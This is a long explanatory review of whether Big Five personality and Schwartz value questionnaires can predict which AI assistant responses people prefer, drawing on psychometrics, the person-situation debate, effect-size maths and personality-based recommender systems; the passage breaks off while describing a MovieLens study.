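# Do Personality and Value Inventories Predict What People Want from AI Responses?

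## What the inventories measure and what predicting a preference requires

A personality or value inventory is a standard questionnaire that scores people on a handful of traits or values. Two families dominate the research. One measures the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The other measures the basic values in a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which arranges human motivations in a circle. Psychologists developed both to describe how people differ, long before language models were in use.

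People who make the same request to an AI assistant often want different responses. They may differ on whether the reply should be warm or brisk, or on whether it should make the case for taking a risky job or staying put. Developers therefore look for ways to describe a user to the system. Inventory scores appeal to them because a person could spend a few minutes on one questionnaire, and the results might then be useful for every topic. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) argue that signals from particular interactions are "fragmentary and situationally bound", whereas values as psychologists define them hold across situations, so a value profile should carry over to new requests.

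That is a fairly demanding claim. Judging the evidence for it requires knowing something about what goes into the scores and defining what it means to predict a preference from them.

### The Big Five and how a score comes about

*Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2026) describes openness as curiosity and creativity, conscientiousness as organisation and diligence, extraversion as sociability and energy, agreeableness as cooperation and warmth, and neuroticism as anxiety and distress. Some studies instead report emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, which reverses the sign. All five are traits, which *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines as enduring tendencies, as opposed to states, which reflect a person's temporary condition.

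The 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI), which John and Srivastava described in a 1999 handbook chapter, is widely used. *Self Report Measures for Love and Compassion Research*, a collection of questionnaires, reprints it in full. Each item completes the sentence "I see myself as someone who...", for instance with "is talkative", and the respondent marks agreement from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Eight items measure extraversion. Agreeing with five of them indicates more extraversion, while agreeing with the other three ("is reserved", "tends to be quiet", "is sometimes shy, inhibited") indicates less, so the scorer reverses those three by subtracting each answer from 6. Someone who answers 4 to each of the five and 2 to each of the three scores 5 × 4 + 3 × 4 = 32, on a range from 8 to 40. Some researchers use the average instead, here 4.0, which only changes the scale.

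Adding up answers loses information, because a talkative person who is shy with strangers and a quiet person with a lot of energy can get the same extraversion total. A later revision, *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)*, recovers some of that information by splitting the five domains into 15 narrower facets. A total also means little on its own, since "high in extraversion" means high compared with other people. Researchers therefore usually standardise totals by subtracting the sample's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so a score of +1 is one standard deviation above average.

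Forty-four items is a lot for someone who only wants help with an email, but shorter forms exist. *The mini-IPIP scales* (2006) shortens a 50-item form to 20 items, four per trait. The *Ten Item Personality Measure (TIPI)* by Gosling, Rentfrow and Swann (2003) has two items per trait, rated on a seven-point scale. For extraversion, the second item is reverse-scored, so a respondent who gives 5 to "extraverted, enthusiastic" and 2 to "reserved, quiet" scores 5.5, the average of 5 and 6. *A Short Scale for Assessing the Big Five Dimensions of Personality*, by Rammstedt, Kemper and colleagues, presents another ten-item form that takes about one minute.

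Gosling and colleagues describe their ten-item scale as somewhat inferior to standard instruments and suggest using it when time is short or personality is not the main topic. Each score comes from only two answers, so one careless answer changes it a lot, and random error in a score makes any real link with preferences look weaker than it is. A study that finds no link using a ten-item scale is therefore weaker evidence that traits don't predict preferences than one that finds none using the full BFI.

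### Schwartz's circle of values

In Schwartz's theory, values are broad goals that people treat as guiding principles in their lives. The original version arranges ten values in a circle: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (concern for the people close to one), tradition, conformity, and security, which sits next to power. Schwartz (2021) explains in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that the order reflects which goals are compatible. People can pursue neighbouring values through the same action, but pursuing one value gets in the way of the values opposite it. Two broad conflicts organise the circle: openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement (power and achievement) against self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence).

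Schwartz treats the circle of values as a continuum, so how many values it is divided into is a matter of convenience. The refined theory has 19. For example, it separates freedom of thought from freedom of action, and adds humility and "face", the wish to protect one's public image.

Researchers can use the circle to predict the pattern of a result across values, which they can't do with five separate traits. If a value relates to some outcome, its neighbours should relate to it somewhat less, and the relation should keep falling on both sides to a lowest point. Schwartz gives the example of religiosity, for which the relation is highest with tradition and lowest with hedonism. The same pattern should hold for AI responses, so if people who rank tradition high prefer a certain kind of advice, people who rank conformity or security high should lean the same way. If one value predicts a preference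 and both its neighbours predict the reverse, several different motives could be at work, but in a small sample chance looks more likely.

The structure has held up well. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2022) analysed answers from 53,472 people and recovered the theorised order of all 19 values across the groups. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found broadly the same circle among 9,590 Chinese respondents, with some values out of their expected places. These results are good evidence that the questionnaire measures something orderly, but they don't directly show which AI response anyone would pick.

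Both studies used the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR), which has 57 items, three for each of the 19 values. Each item describes a person in one sentence, and respondents rate how much that person is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (like me very much). One of Schwartz's examples, for hedonism, is "It is important to her to have a good time." Nine in ten respondents finish in four to eight minutes. The portraits don't mention settings such as work or family, because Schwartz wants to measure priorities that hold across settings.

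Researchers then usually centre the scores, which means subtracting each person's own average rating. For example, if one respondent rates benevolence 6, tradition 5 and power 4, and another rates them 4, 3 and 2, the first appears to care as much about power as the second does about benevolence. Subtracting their averages (5 and 3) gives both respondents +1, 0 and −1, because they have the same priorities but use the scale differently. The psychological reason for centring is that most decisions involve giving up some of one value to get more of another, and those decisions depend on how the person ranks their values. *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)* (Sandy, Gosling and colleagues, 2016) also describes an alternative, which is to keep the original ratings and enter each person's average into the analysis as a separate variable.

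A person's average rating may reflect more than a habit of marking high or low. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, point out that someone who rates every value low may care less about values as guides to life, and that this could matter for some outcomes. Centring also changes results. In a meta-analysis they discuss, the correlation between agreeableness and the value of power is −.25 with raw ratings and −.57 with centred ones. Both figures are valid, but the second concerns the importance of power relative to a person's other values. Schwartz's scoring manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data* (2016), specifies which kinds of analysis should use centred scores.

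Centring also makes each person's scores add up to zero, so nobody can score above average on all 19 values, and anyone who knows 18 of the scores can work out the last. Separate claims about the 19 values therefore overlap more than they seem to.

### What counts as a response preference

A response preference is a person's choice between two or more AI responses to the same request, or the difference between the ratings that person gives them. Choosing between two responses shown side by side is quick and avoids rating scales, but it does not show how strongly the person prefers one. Ratings do show this, but they also reflect how each person uses the scale. Some people rate everything high, and subtracting one of a person's ratings from another removes that effect. Some people use the full width of the scale, which makes the differences between their ratings larger but does not change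 which response they rate higher.

Some experiments collect ratings without observing a preference in this sense. Rahman and Desai had 150 people plan a trip with one of three assistants, which expressed all five traits weakly, moderately or strongly. Fifty people used each assistant and then rated it. The moderate assistant had the best average ratings, which is evidence about people in general. But no participant compared two assistants, so the data don't directly show which one any given person would have preferred.

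### Traits as coordinates for preferences

The hope behind using inventories can be written as an equation. For a person i and a response j, let

u(i,j) = b·x(j) + z(i)·W·x(j) + e(i,j)

Here u(i,j) is how much person i values response j. The list x(j) describes the response in numbers, such as its length, its warmth or how strongly it expresses tradition. The weights in b show how much people like each feature on average. The list z(i) holds the person's inventory scores. W is a table with a row for each trait and a column for each feature, and each entry is how much liking for the feature rises when the trait score rises by one. The term e(i,j) is the part of the person's liking for the response that the scores and features miss.

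People are not perfectly consistent, so the model yields a probability of choosing response A over response B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[u(i,A) − u(i,B)]))

If the two responses are equally good for someone, the chance that they prefer A is 50 per cent. An advantage of 1 for A raises it to 73 per cent, and an advantage of 3 raises it to 95 per cent. This logistic form is the Bradley–Terry model.

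Only the difference between the two values enters the formula, and a good deal follows from that. Suppose agreeable people like everything an assistant writes a bit more. That adds some amount c(i) to the value of every response, an amount that depends on the person alone, and it cancels:

[u(i,A) + c(i)] − [u(i,B) + c(i)] = u(i,A) − u(i,B)

A researcher could find a strong correlation between agreeableness and satisfaction with an assistant, and a developer choosing between two replies would have learned nothing from it. Written out, what survives the subtraction is

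u(i,A) − u(i,B) = [b + z(i)·W]·[x(A) − x(B)] + e(i,A) − e(i,B)

The b term is the main effect, the average difference between responses regardless of people's traits. The W term is the trait-by-response interaction, a difference that changes with the trait score. If every entry of W is zero, the inventory can't help choose a response, even if it describes the person well.

An interaction can still be too weak to change which reply a person prefers. The table shows invented ratings, from 1 to 10, of a warm reply and a brisk reply to the same request.

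| Pattern | Low agreeableness: warm / brisk | High agreeableness: warm / brisk | Better reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person rates everything higher | 5 / 5 | 7 / 7 | No difference |
| Main effect | 7 / 5 | 7 / 5 | Warm for both |
| Interaction without crossover | 6 / 5 | 8 / 5 | Warm for both |
| Crossover interaction | 5 / 7 | 7 / 5 | Brisk for low, warm for high |

In the third row, agreeableness affects how strongly people prefer the warm reply. It leads by one point among low scorers and by three among high scorers, a difference that a statistical test would detect with enough participants. A developer would still send everyone the warm reply unless warmth had a drawback, such as added length, in which case the size of the lead would matter. People high and low on the trait prefer different replies only in the last row, the crossover interaction.

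How often a crossover occurs depends on how large the trait's effect is relative to the average advantage of one response. For a single trait and two responses that differ by one unit on a single feature, the advantage of A is b + w·z, where w is the one entry in W, and it changes sign at z = −b/w. With b = 1 and w = 0.2, the crossover is at a trait score of −5, five standard deviations below average, and almost nobody scores that low. With b = 0.2 and w = 0.4, it is at −0.5, and about 31 per cent of people score below that if scores follow a bell curve. Even then, the gain from using the trait score is modest. Leaving e aside, giving everyone A gives about 55 per cent of people the response they would have picked, and choosing by trait score raises that to about 59 per cent, because many people score close to the crossover and individual choices are noisy. Anything that makes one response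 better for nearly everyone, such as getting the facts right, moves the crossover further from the average score.

### Designs that fix the link in advance

Estimating W requires choices from many people whose scores are known. A shortcut is to assume W, usually by supposing that people want responses that resemble them. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system makes this assumption. A language model labels each of the 19 values as irrelevant (0), partly relevant (0.5) or central (1) to the request. The system multiplies these labels by the user's centred scores, and the response targets the two values with the highest products. For example, a user might ask whether to take a job far from ageing parents. If benevolence and achievement are central and tradition is partly relevant, and the user's scores on the three are +0.9, −0.4 and +1.2, the products are 0.9, −0.4 and 0.6, so the answer should stress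 benevolence and tradition.

In the equation, this sets W so that a high score on a value always means a liking for responses that express it. That's a reasonable guess, but it could be wrong for some people. Someone who values tradition, for example, may turn to an assistant precisely to hear the other side. Poole and Jahanbakhsh state that their goal "is not to predict user choices", so a close fit between response and profile in their results shows that the system did what they built it to do, but not whether users like the outcome.

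Match scores, which measure how close a user's trait profile is to the profile an assistant was told to express, make a similar assumption. Rahman and Desai compute theirs from the straight-line distance between the two profiles across all five traits. The trouble with distances is easiest to see with the squared version, where z(i) is the user's profile, x(j) the assistant's, and both count from the average person:

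−|z(i) − x(j)|² = −|z(i)|² + 2 z(i)·x(j) − |x(j)|²

The first term on the right depends only on the person, so it cancels when that person chooses between assistants. The last term depends only on the assistant, so it is a main effect that penalizes assistants with extreme personalities. Only the middle term is an interaction between person and assistant. Match scores can therefore correlate with liking even when no interaction exists. If everyone likes a moderate assistant best, and a moderate assistant is the closest match for most people, well-matched users will report higher satisfaction even though their own traits don't affect it.

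For one questionnaire to serve every topic, both the scores and W must stay the same from topic to topic. Schwartz allows that a person's priorities in a particular setting may vary around the general ones. W may vary too, since agreeableness might go with a liking for warmth when the request is about a quarrel with a friend but make no difference when it is about a spreadsheet. If so, the user still fills in the questionnaire only once, but somebody has to learn a new W for each topic, which cancels much of the effort saved. Relevance labels of the kind Poole and Jahanbakhsh use are one attempt to handle this, since they switch values on and off by request and apply none to purely factual requests. Even among requests for personal advice, Poole and Jahanbakhsh found a conflict between values in only 25 per cent, in a sample of 10,000 opening messages from real conversations with chatbots.

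### Three questions, and the value of cheaper information

It helps to separate three questions: whether a trait correlates with preferences, whether it changes which response is best for someone, and whether it improves prediction beyond other information that is easier to get (incremental validity). A yes to one does not imply a yes to the next. The first is the easiest to answer but the least useful to a developer, especially since correlations between broad traits and single choices tend to be small. The second requires evidence of a crossover, where people high and low on the trait prefer different responses, ideally from people who each judged several responses to the same request.

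The natural test of incremental validity is to fit the model twice, with and without the inventory scores, and compare how well each version predicts choices not used in the fitting. The result depends on what the version without scores includes. Almost any model that takes into account which response most people prefer can easily beat chance without a questionnaire. A fairer baseline would also use the wording of the request, any instruction the user has given ("keep it short") and the user's earlier choices.

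A person's earlier choices are an especially hard baseline for an inventory to beat. The expression b + z(i)·W estimates how much one person cares about each feature of a response from how people with similar scores tend to choose. The person's own choices are direct evidence of those weights, and they also reflect some of the taste that the inventory misses and that falls under e(i,j) in the equation. As the record of choices grows, the questionnaire estimate adds less and less.

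Inventories should therefore be most useful at a cold start, when a system has no record of a new user's choices. Even then, the system could instead ask the user directly what kind of answer they like. That takes a few seconds, compared with about a minute for a ten-item personality scale and four to eight minutes for the PVQ-RR, and the reply can be interpreted without W.

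## How closely traits and values track specific choices in psychology

Psychologists argued for decades about how well questionnaire scores predict what people do. Most of their evidence is correlations between a trait and a behaviour, so it can't show whether a trait changes which AI response is best for someone. Developers can still use it to judge how large a correlation to expect, and the size of that correlation limits how much a score could help them.

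### The .30 ceiling

Walter Mischel's book *Personality and Assessment* (1968) started the argument over how well traits predict behaviour. Mischel coined the term "personality coefficient" for the correlation of .20 to .30 that researchers kept finding between questionnaire traits and behaviour measured in some other way. Even a correlation of .30 means that the trait score accounts for only 9 per cent (.30 squared) of the differences in behaviour between people. Funder (2009) notes in *Persons, behaviors and situations* that Richard Nisbett later raised the upper limit for such correlations to .40.

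Research on attitudes, meaning people's evaluations of things as good or bad, had the same problem. Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, describe a 1937 study in which Corey measured students' attitudes to cheating and then let them mark their own tests. Their attitudes had virtually no correlation with whether they cheated. By the late 1960s there were at least 45 similar studies, and Wicker concluded in a 1969 review that the correlations were "rarely above .30, and often are near zero". Attitudes seem closer to tastes than broad traits do, so these weak correlations are a discouraging precedent for predicting tastes from traits.

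Defenders of personality replied that a correlation of .40 is not small. W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *The Person-Situation Debate* compares it with the effects of situations in famous experiments. Funder and Ozer re-examined classic studies of obedience, attitude change and helping, and found situational effects equivalent to correlations of .36 to .42. A wider review put the typical effect of a situation at .21. If traits predict behaviour about as well as situations do, there is little reason to dismiss traits as unreal. But knowing that other predictors are also weak doesn't help a developer decide which reply to send.

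Mischel's limit did not apply to correlations between two questionnaires, which are often much higher. People choosing between two AI responses are judging a text rather than describing themselves, so .20 to .30 is probably the better starting guess for correlations with these choices.

### What averaging over occasions does

Seymour Epstein replied to Mischel in 1979 that researchers had been wrong to focus on predicting single acts, because a person's average behaviour is far more predictable. A sociable person may be tired or in a hurry on any one occasion, but such influences tend to cancel out over many occasions.

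Ajzen and colleagues recount a study, published by Fishbein and Ajzen in 1974, in which participants filled in several scales of their attitudes to religion and reported which of 100 religious behaviours they performed. The attitudes mostly predicted individual behaviours poorly, but they correlated between .61 and .71 with the total across all 100.

A simple formula shows where the increase comes from. If a trait correlates r with each single choice, and any two choices by the same person correlate c with each other, then the trait's correlation with the average of n choices is

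r(n) = r · √(n / (1 + (n − 1)·c))

If a score correlates .2 with each choice and the choices correlate .1 with one another, the score correlates .46 with the average of ten choices and .61 with the average of 100. Averaging does not make the individual choices easier to predict.

Epstein's argument is a reasonable defence of using traits to set a default for AI responses, but a weak one for using them to choose each response. Suppose the 100 choices are all between a warm reply and a brisk one, and half of users lean towards each overall. A developer who used the trait score to set one permanent tone for each user would match the overall preference of about 70 per cent of users. But only about 56 per cent of individual replies would have the tone the user wanted for that request.

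### Life outcomes and everyday behaviour

The best recent evidence that trait correlations are real comes from *The Life Outcomes of Personality Replication Project* (Soto, 2019). It repeated 78 published tests of links between a Big Five trait and a life outcome, with a median sample of 1,504 people. The result was statistically significant in the expected direction in 87 per cent of the tests, and the effects were typically 77 per cent as strong as the originals. That is a good record for psychology, where many famous findings have failed to replicate.

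*Do Links Between Personality and Life Outcomes Generalize?* (Soto, 2020), a follow-up on the same 6,126 American adults, tested whether the links hold for different groups of people. Of the 415 possible trait-outcome pairs, 293 had a correlation of at least .10 among men, women or both, and only 33 of those differed meaningfully by gender. Most links also held across age and ethnic groups. However, many became considerably weaker once the analysis controlled for the other four traits. Part of the apparent effect of agreeableness, for example, comes from what it shares with conscientiousness and emotional stability.

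The typical correlation in these data is small. Stewart, Mõttus and colleagues (2022), in *The finer details?*, analysed the 53 outcomes with the most respondents and found an average absolute correlation of .20 between traits and outcomes. To test how much of this came from general habits of answering, such as a tendency to describe oneself favourably, they removed what all the questionnaire items had in common, and the average fell to .11. The five traits together still predicted the outcomes as well as before, so the shared part had inflated the separate correlations without improving the overall prediction.

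There are two reasons to expect traits to predict preferences for AI responses even less well. First, participants reported their traits and outcomes in the same survey, and Soto noted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Most Links Between Personality Traits and Life Outcomes Are Replicable, Study Shows* that replication effects tended to be larger when both the original study and the replication relied on self-report. Second, many of the outcomes, such as life satisfaction, sum up a large part of someone's life, so they already benefit from the averaging that Epstein described.

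Everyday behaviours are somewhat closer to a choice between two replies. Elleman and colleagues correlated the Big Five with how often people did each of 200 ordinary things. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* reports that, for the ten behaviours most strongly related to each trait, the average correlation ranged from .18 for emotional stability to .36 for extraversion. These averages cover only the strongest correlations out of 200, which are partly inflated by chance, so a behaviour picked in advance would usually have a weaker one. Some links are also hard to anticipate. In a similar search through 400 behaviours, Chapman and Goldberg found that people who scored high on intellect, a trait close to openness, more often lounged around the house naked.

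Studies of single acts also often measure traits with very few items. Most of the 17 studies in the meta-analysis *Big Five personality traits and voting* used only one or two items per trait, so their correlations probably understate the real links between personality and voting.

Values have a similar record. *Values and Behavior* (Bardi and Schwartz, 2003) reports three studies comparing values with common behaviours that express them. Stimulation and tradition related strongly to their corresponding behaviours. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction related moderately, while security, conformity, achievement and benevolence related only marginally. The test was fairly generous, because the behaviours were recurrent and expressed the value in question. The weak result for benevolence is a problem for using values to choose advice, because many personal dilemmas involve care for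 family and friends.

In *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, Lee, Bardi and colleagues describe relations between values and behaviour as usually weak to moderate. They propose that a value relates more strongly to behaviour among people who consider it important, though the evidence for this is mixed. If they are right, a system would do better to use only the values a user ranks near the top.

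### Why a broad score is a poor match for one choice

*Attitude-Behavior Relations* (Ajzen and Fishbein, 1977) suggests that mismatched measures can produce the low correlations even when people are consistent. Every behaviour has a target, an action, a context and a time. In the studies the paper reviewed, attitudes predicted behaviour strongly only when the two measures matched at least in target and action. Psychologists now call this the principle of compatibility.

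Ajzen and colleagues compare a study of general attitudes with a study of attitudes to a specific behavior. Ostrom used general attitudes to the church to predict specific acts such as attending services and giving money, and the median correlation was .19. Kothandapani used attitudes to using birth control to predict whether people used it, and the median correlation was .68. Someone who feels warmly about the church may give time instead of money, so it is hard to predict a specific act from a general attitude.

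The studies differ in many other ways, so research that varied only how closely the attitude measured matched the behaviour provides better evidence. Kraus combined eight such studies in a 1995 meta-analysis. Attitudes towards the specific behaviour correlated .54 with doing it, while general attitudes correlated .13.

With AI, the behaviour might be choosing (action) a brisk reply (target) to a request for help with a work email (context) this afternoon (time). The agreeableness scale covers cooperation and warmth towards people in general, with none of these specifics. By Ajzen and Fishbein's reasoning, it should therefore predict the choice badly even if both measures were free of error. The compatible measure would be a question such as "Do you want brisk replies when you ask for help with work emails?" A system could simply ask a new user something close to that.

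The analogy is imperfect because Kraus's studies concern attitudes, not traits. If anything, a trait is further from the behaviour than a general attitude is. A general attitude to the church at least concerns the church, whereas a trait item such as "is talkative" doesn't concern AI responses.

A general attitude can still predict a single act well when the person has something at stake. Sivacek and Crano measured students' attitudes to a proposed compulsory exam and recorded whether they signed a petition against it, volunteered to help the campaign and pledged hours of work. Attitudes correlated with single acts at .24 to .42 among the students the exam would affect least, and at .60 to .74 among those it would affect most. Similarly, traits and values might predict preferences better for advice about a career or a divorce than for help with a spreadsheet. However, the students' attitudes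 were about the exam itself, so they were more closely tied to the acts than a general trait or value would be.

### Facets and single items

Another possible explanation for the low correlations is that the five trait totals lose useful information. Suppose sociable people like chatty replies and assertive people like blunt ones. Sociability and assertiveness are both facets of extraversion in the BFI-2, so these preferences could cancel out, and extraversion would appear unrelated to the style of reply people prefer. In an example from health research, Stewart and colleagues note that neuroticism correlates with body weight, but often only because of its impulsiveness facet.

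They tested the idea on Soto's data with three sets of predictors: the five domain totals, the 15 facets and the 60 separate items. For each outcome, they fitted a model to a random two-thirds of the respondents and tested it on the remaining third, repeating this 100 times with different splits. Testing on new people matters because 60 items can fit chance patterns much more easily than five totals.

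On average, the domains explained 16.6 per cent of the variation in an outcome, the facets 18.0 per cent and the items 20.9 per cent. Items explained the most variation for 51 of the 53 outcomes. They still explained 20.0 per cent after the researchers removed what each item shared with the domains and facets, so much of the predictive information lies outside the Big Five as usually scored. An earlier study by Seeboth and Mõttus of more than 8,000 British participants also found that items predicted better than domains for 37 of 40 outcomes, most of which were measured five years after the traits.

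*Leveraging a more nuanced view of personality* (Mõttus, Bates and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger relative gain for ten other outcomes. Domains explained a median of 4.2 per cent of the variation, facets 5.9 per cent and items 9.7 per cent. The gain comes from using many items together. In *Personality nuances and mortality risk*, a study of more than 22,000 people, single items added little to the matching domain in predicting who died, but all the items together predicted deaths better than the five domains did.

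So the reply is correct, but the improvement is modest. In Stewart and colleagues' results, going from domains to items is roughly like raising a correlation from .41 to .46. Using items would also require a developer to estimate 60 weights for each feature of a response instead of five. Stewart and colleagues' models learned their weights from about 2,000 people per outcome, which is a lot of people to recruit for every feature and perhaps every topic.

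Items seem to predict better than totals because they carry more separate pieces of information, not because they match the outcome in breadth. Stewart and colleagues had raters judge how broad or specific each outcome was, and breadth made almost no difference to how well any of the three sets predicted it. The results therefore don't add support for compatibility, even though items are narrower than totals. Ajzen and Fishbein require the measure to concern the same action and target as the outcome, and the item "keeps things neat and tidy" is no closer to a choice between two replies than the conscientiousness total is.

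Narrowing a measure far enough does make it match a specific choice, but Funder warns that narrow traits predict well almost by definition and explain little. Concluding that someone is dominant in business meetings because they tend to dominate business meetings adds no information. A developer may not mind this circularity, since a question about brisk replies is useful even if it only predicts a liking for brisk replies. But the answer no longer carries over to other topics, which was the reason for wanting an inventory.

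### From a correlation to a decision

It is hard to judge from a correlation of .2 alone how often a developer would choose the right response. Take two responses, A and B, that are equally popular. Assume that trait scores and the strength of people's preference for A over B both follow a bell curve, and that they correlate r. The sensible rule is to send A to everyone above average on the trait and B to everyone below. It picks the preferred response with probability

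1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula comes from writing the strength of preference as r·z + √(1 − r²)·n, where z is the standardised trait score and n is everything else that affects the preference. Plotting people by z and n gives a round cloud of points. The developer's guess switches at the line z = 0, and the true preference switches at the line r·z + √(1 − r²)·n = 0. These lines cross at an angle of arccos(r). The guess is wrong in the two opposite wedges between them, which hold a share arccos(r)/π of the points, so it is right for the remaining 1 − arccos(r)/π.

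Guessing that a person who is above average on one measure is also above average on another is right 53 per cent of the time when the two correlate at r = .1, 56 per cent at r = .2 and 60 per cent at r = .3. Wuensch (2015), in *CL: The Common Language Effect Size Statistic*, credits the formula for these percentages to Dunlap and illustrates it with the heights of fathers and sons, which correlated .40 in data from 1896. At that correlation, a taller-than-average father has a 63 per cent chance of having a taller-than-average son.

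The W. W. Norton textbook gives a higher figure, 70 per cent, for the same correlation of .40. It uses a method by Rosenthal and Rubin that amounts to 1/2 + r/2, which is right when both variables are yes-or-no and evenly split. For a trait score and a preference that both vary by degrees, 63 per cent is the better figure. At r = .2, the rule is right about 56 per cent of the time if the researcher correlated the trait with the strength of the preference, and about 58 per cent if the researcher correlated it with the choice of A or B.

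A trait score helps most in predicting a choice when the two responses are equally popular. If 70 per cent of people prefer A, the average preference is 0.52 standard deviations towards A, and the expected preference of someone with trait score z is 0.52 + r·z. The best guess changes to B only when this is negative, which means z is below −0.52/r. At r = .2, that is more than 2.6 standard deviations below average, and about 1 person in 230 scores that low.

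| Correlation | Correct picks, A and B equally popular | People for whom the best guess becomes B when 70% prefer A | Correct picks when 70% prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Nobody | 70.0% |
| .1 | 53% | About 1 in 13 million | 70.0% |
| .2 | 56% | About 1 in 230 | 70.0% |
| .3 | 60% | About 1 in 25 | 70.4% |
| .4 | 63% | About 1 in 11 | 71.5% |
| .54 | 68% | About 1 in 6 | 74.2% |

The last column assumes that the developer always makes the best guess. Without a trait score, sending everyone A is right 70 per cent of the time. Among 10,000 users, using a trait correlated .2 with the preference would change the response for about 44, and the developer would get roughly two more choices right overall. The gain is small because those 44 users are only slightly more likely to prefer B than A. Even someone three standard deviations below average on the trait has only a 53 per cent chance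 of preferring B.

The .4 row corresponds roughly to how well all five traits together predicted the average outcome in Stewart and colleagues' data, and the .54 row to Kraus's result for attitudes towards the specific behaviour. Even with these stronger predictors, most users would still get response A.

A correlation of .2 can still reflect a real relationship. Soto calculates that a sample of 1,500 people has a 97 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of .10. A study of that size could show convincingly that a trait relates to a preference, yet a developer who used the trait might still send almost every user the same response as before.

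## Recommender systems that used personality or values

Researchers have been adding personality scores to recommender systems, the software that suggests films, songs or posts, since at least 2009. This work is closer to a developer's problem than most of the psychology research is, because several studies tested incremental validity by comparing predictions made with and without the scores.

### Borrowing other people's ratings

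Most recommenders rely on collaborative filtering, which predicts how much a person will like an item from the ratings of people with similar histories. In its older form, the system finds people who have already rated film j, measures how similar each of them is to person i, and averages their opinions with more weight on the similar ones:

predicted rating(i,j) = m(i) + [Σ s(i,k)·d(k,j)] / [Σ |s(i,k)|]

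Here m(i) is person i's average rating, s(i,k) is the similarity between i and another user k, and d(k,j) is how far k rated film j above or below k's own average. The system normally computes similarity from the films that both people have rated. A new user has rated nothing, so the system can compute neither m(i) nor s(i,k) for them.

Personality can fill that gap by entering the similarity:

s(i,k) = α·(trait similarity) + (1 − α)·(rating similarity)

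*Big-Five, MPTI, Eysenck or HEXACO* (2021) describes a system that uses only trait similarity for a new user and adds rating similarity once the person starts to rate. The weight on trait similarity is α, and the weight on rating similarity is 1 − α. Suppose Ben rated a horror film one star above his average and Carla rated it one star below hers. Ana is new, and her trait similarity is .8 to Ben and .2 to Carla. With α = 1, the system predicts that she will rate the film 0.6 stars above average. Ana then rates 30 other films, and her rating similarity is .1 to Ben and .9 to Carla. With α lowered to .2, her combined similarity is .24 to Ben and .76 to Carla, and the prediction falls to 0.52 stars below average.

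Personality can also enter as an extra feature of the user. Matrix factorisation, a later and generally more accurate kind of collaborative filtering, gives each user a list of numbers p(i) and each item a list q(j). It fits both so that the products p(i)·q(j) reproduce the ratings it already has. Fernández-Tobías, Braunhofer and colleagues (2016), in *Alleviating the New User Problem in Collaborative Filtering by Exploiting Personality Information*, added another list, y(a), for each personality attribute a of the user:

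predicted liking(i,j) = q(j)·[p(i) + Σ y(a)]

For a new user, p(i) is close to zero and the prediction depends on the personality part. As the person's likes come in, p(i) contributes more to the prediction. This model is close to the preference equation for AI responses. The item's list q(j) corresponds to the response features x(j), the sum of the y(a) corresponds to z(i)·W, and p(i) captures taste that the questionnaire misses. The big difference is that the system learns the features of a film from the ratings, so nobody has to choose them. It can do this only because many people have rated the same films.

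### Early gains from about a hundred people

The best-known early test is *Enhancing Collaborative Filtering Systems with Personality Information* (Hu and Pu, 2011), which compared ordinary collaborative filtering with versions that used personality, for new users and for sparse data. Hu and Pu measured how similar two people were by the correlation between their five trait scores. This is a slightly odd choice because it ignores the level of the scores, so a person who scores 5, 4, 3, 4 and 2 perfectly matches one who scores 4, 3, 2, 3 and 1. It also counts all five traits equally, even if only openness matters for music.

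Combining personality with ratings gave significantly better predictions than ratings alone, with a lower mean absolute error (the average gap between predicted and actual ratings). But the data came from only 111 users. Fernández-Tobías and colleagues list three similar studies with samples of 52 to about 100 people. In the smallest study, by Tkalčič and colleagues, trait similarity worked at least as well as rating similarity, especially for new users.

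Samples that small favour the questionnaire. Rating similarity can be calculated only for people who have rated some of the same films, and a group of 111 users may contain few close matches. Trait similarity can be calculated for every pair before they rate anything. A commercial service with millions of users is much more likely to find people with nearly the same history, so rating similarity would be a stronger alternative to the questionnaire there.

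Karumur, Nguyen and Konstan (2016), in *Exploring the Value of Personality in Predicting Rating Behaviors*, describe the improvements reported in this literature as small and conclude that earlier work had shown "no substantial demonstrated impact". Dhelim, Aung and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Personality-Aware Recommendation Systems*, are far more positive and write that such systems "solve" the cold-start problem. The results for new users below suggest that these systems only reduce it.

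Some other systems combine personality with other information, which makes its contribution hard to isolate. *Enabling the Analysis of Personality Aspects in Recommender Systems* (2020) proposes adding users' personality type, interests and knowledge of the subject to matrix factorisation. Rezaei predicted liking for film genres from personality and demographic characteristics combined, with mean errors from 0.18 for drama to 0.34 for musicals. Judging how much the personality questionnaire contributed would also require the same model's errors without it. Braunhofer and colleagues compared personality with demographics and found that personality helped collaborative filtering more.

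### Which tastes go with which traits

If personality improves predictions, there should be visible links between traits and tastes. In 2013, Cantador and colleagues looked for these links among 53,226 Facebook users, across 16 genres each of films, television, books and music. They built a typical personality profile for the fans of each genre and searched for rules linking traits to genres. Fans of a genre can be more open than average while most open people prefer something else, so a group profile alone is of limited use for predicting one person's tastes. Age and gender probably also affect taste, and may explain some of the personality differences between fans of different genres.

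Karumur and colleagues measured how large such differences are on MovieLens, a working film recommender. They used 985,918 ratings from 1,840 users who had completed a questionnaire based on the ten-item scale by Gosling, Rentfrow and Swann. For each trait, they compared low scorers with high scorers, generally those at 2 or below and those at 6 or above on the seven-point scale. They split films by 17 genres, by popularity and by whether their ratings were generally high, middling or low. This gave 510 comparisons across the five traits, and they corrected for the number of tests.

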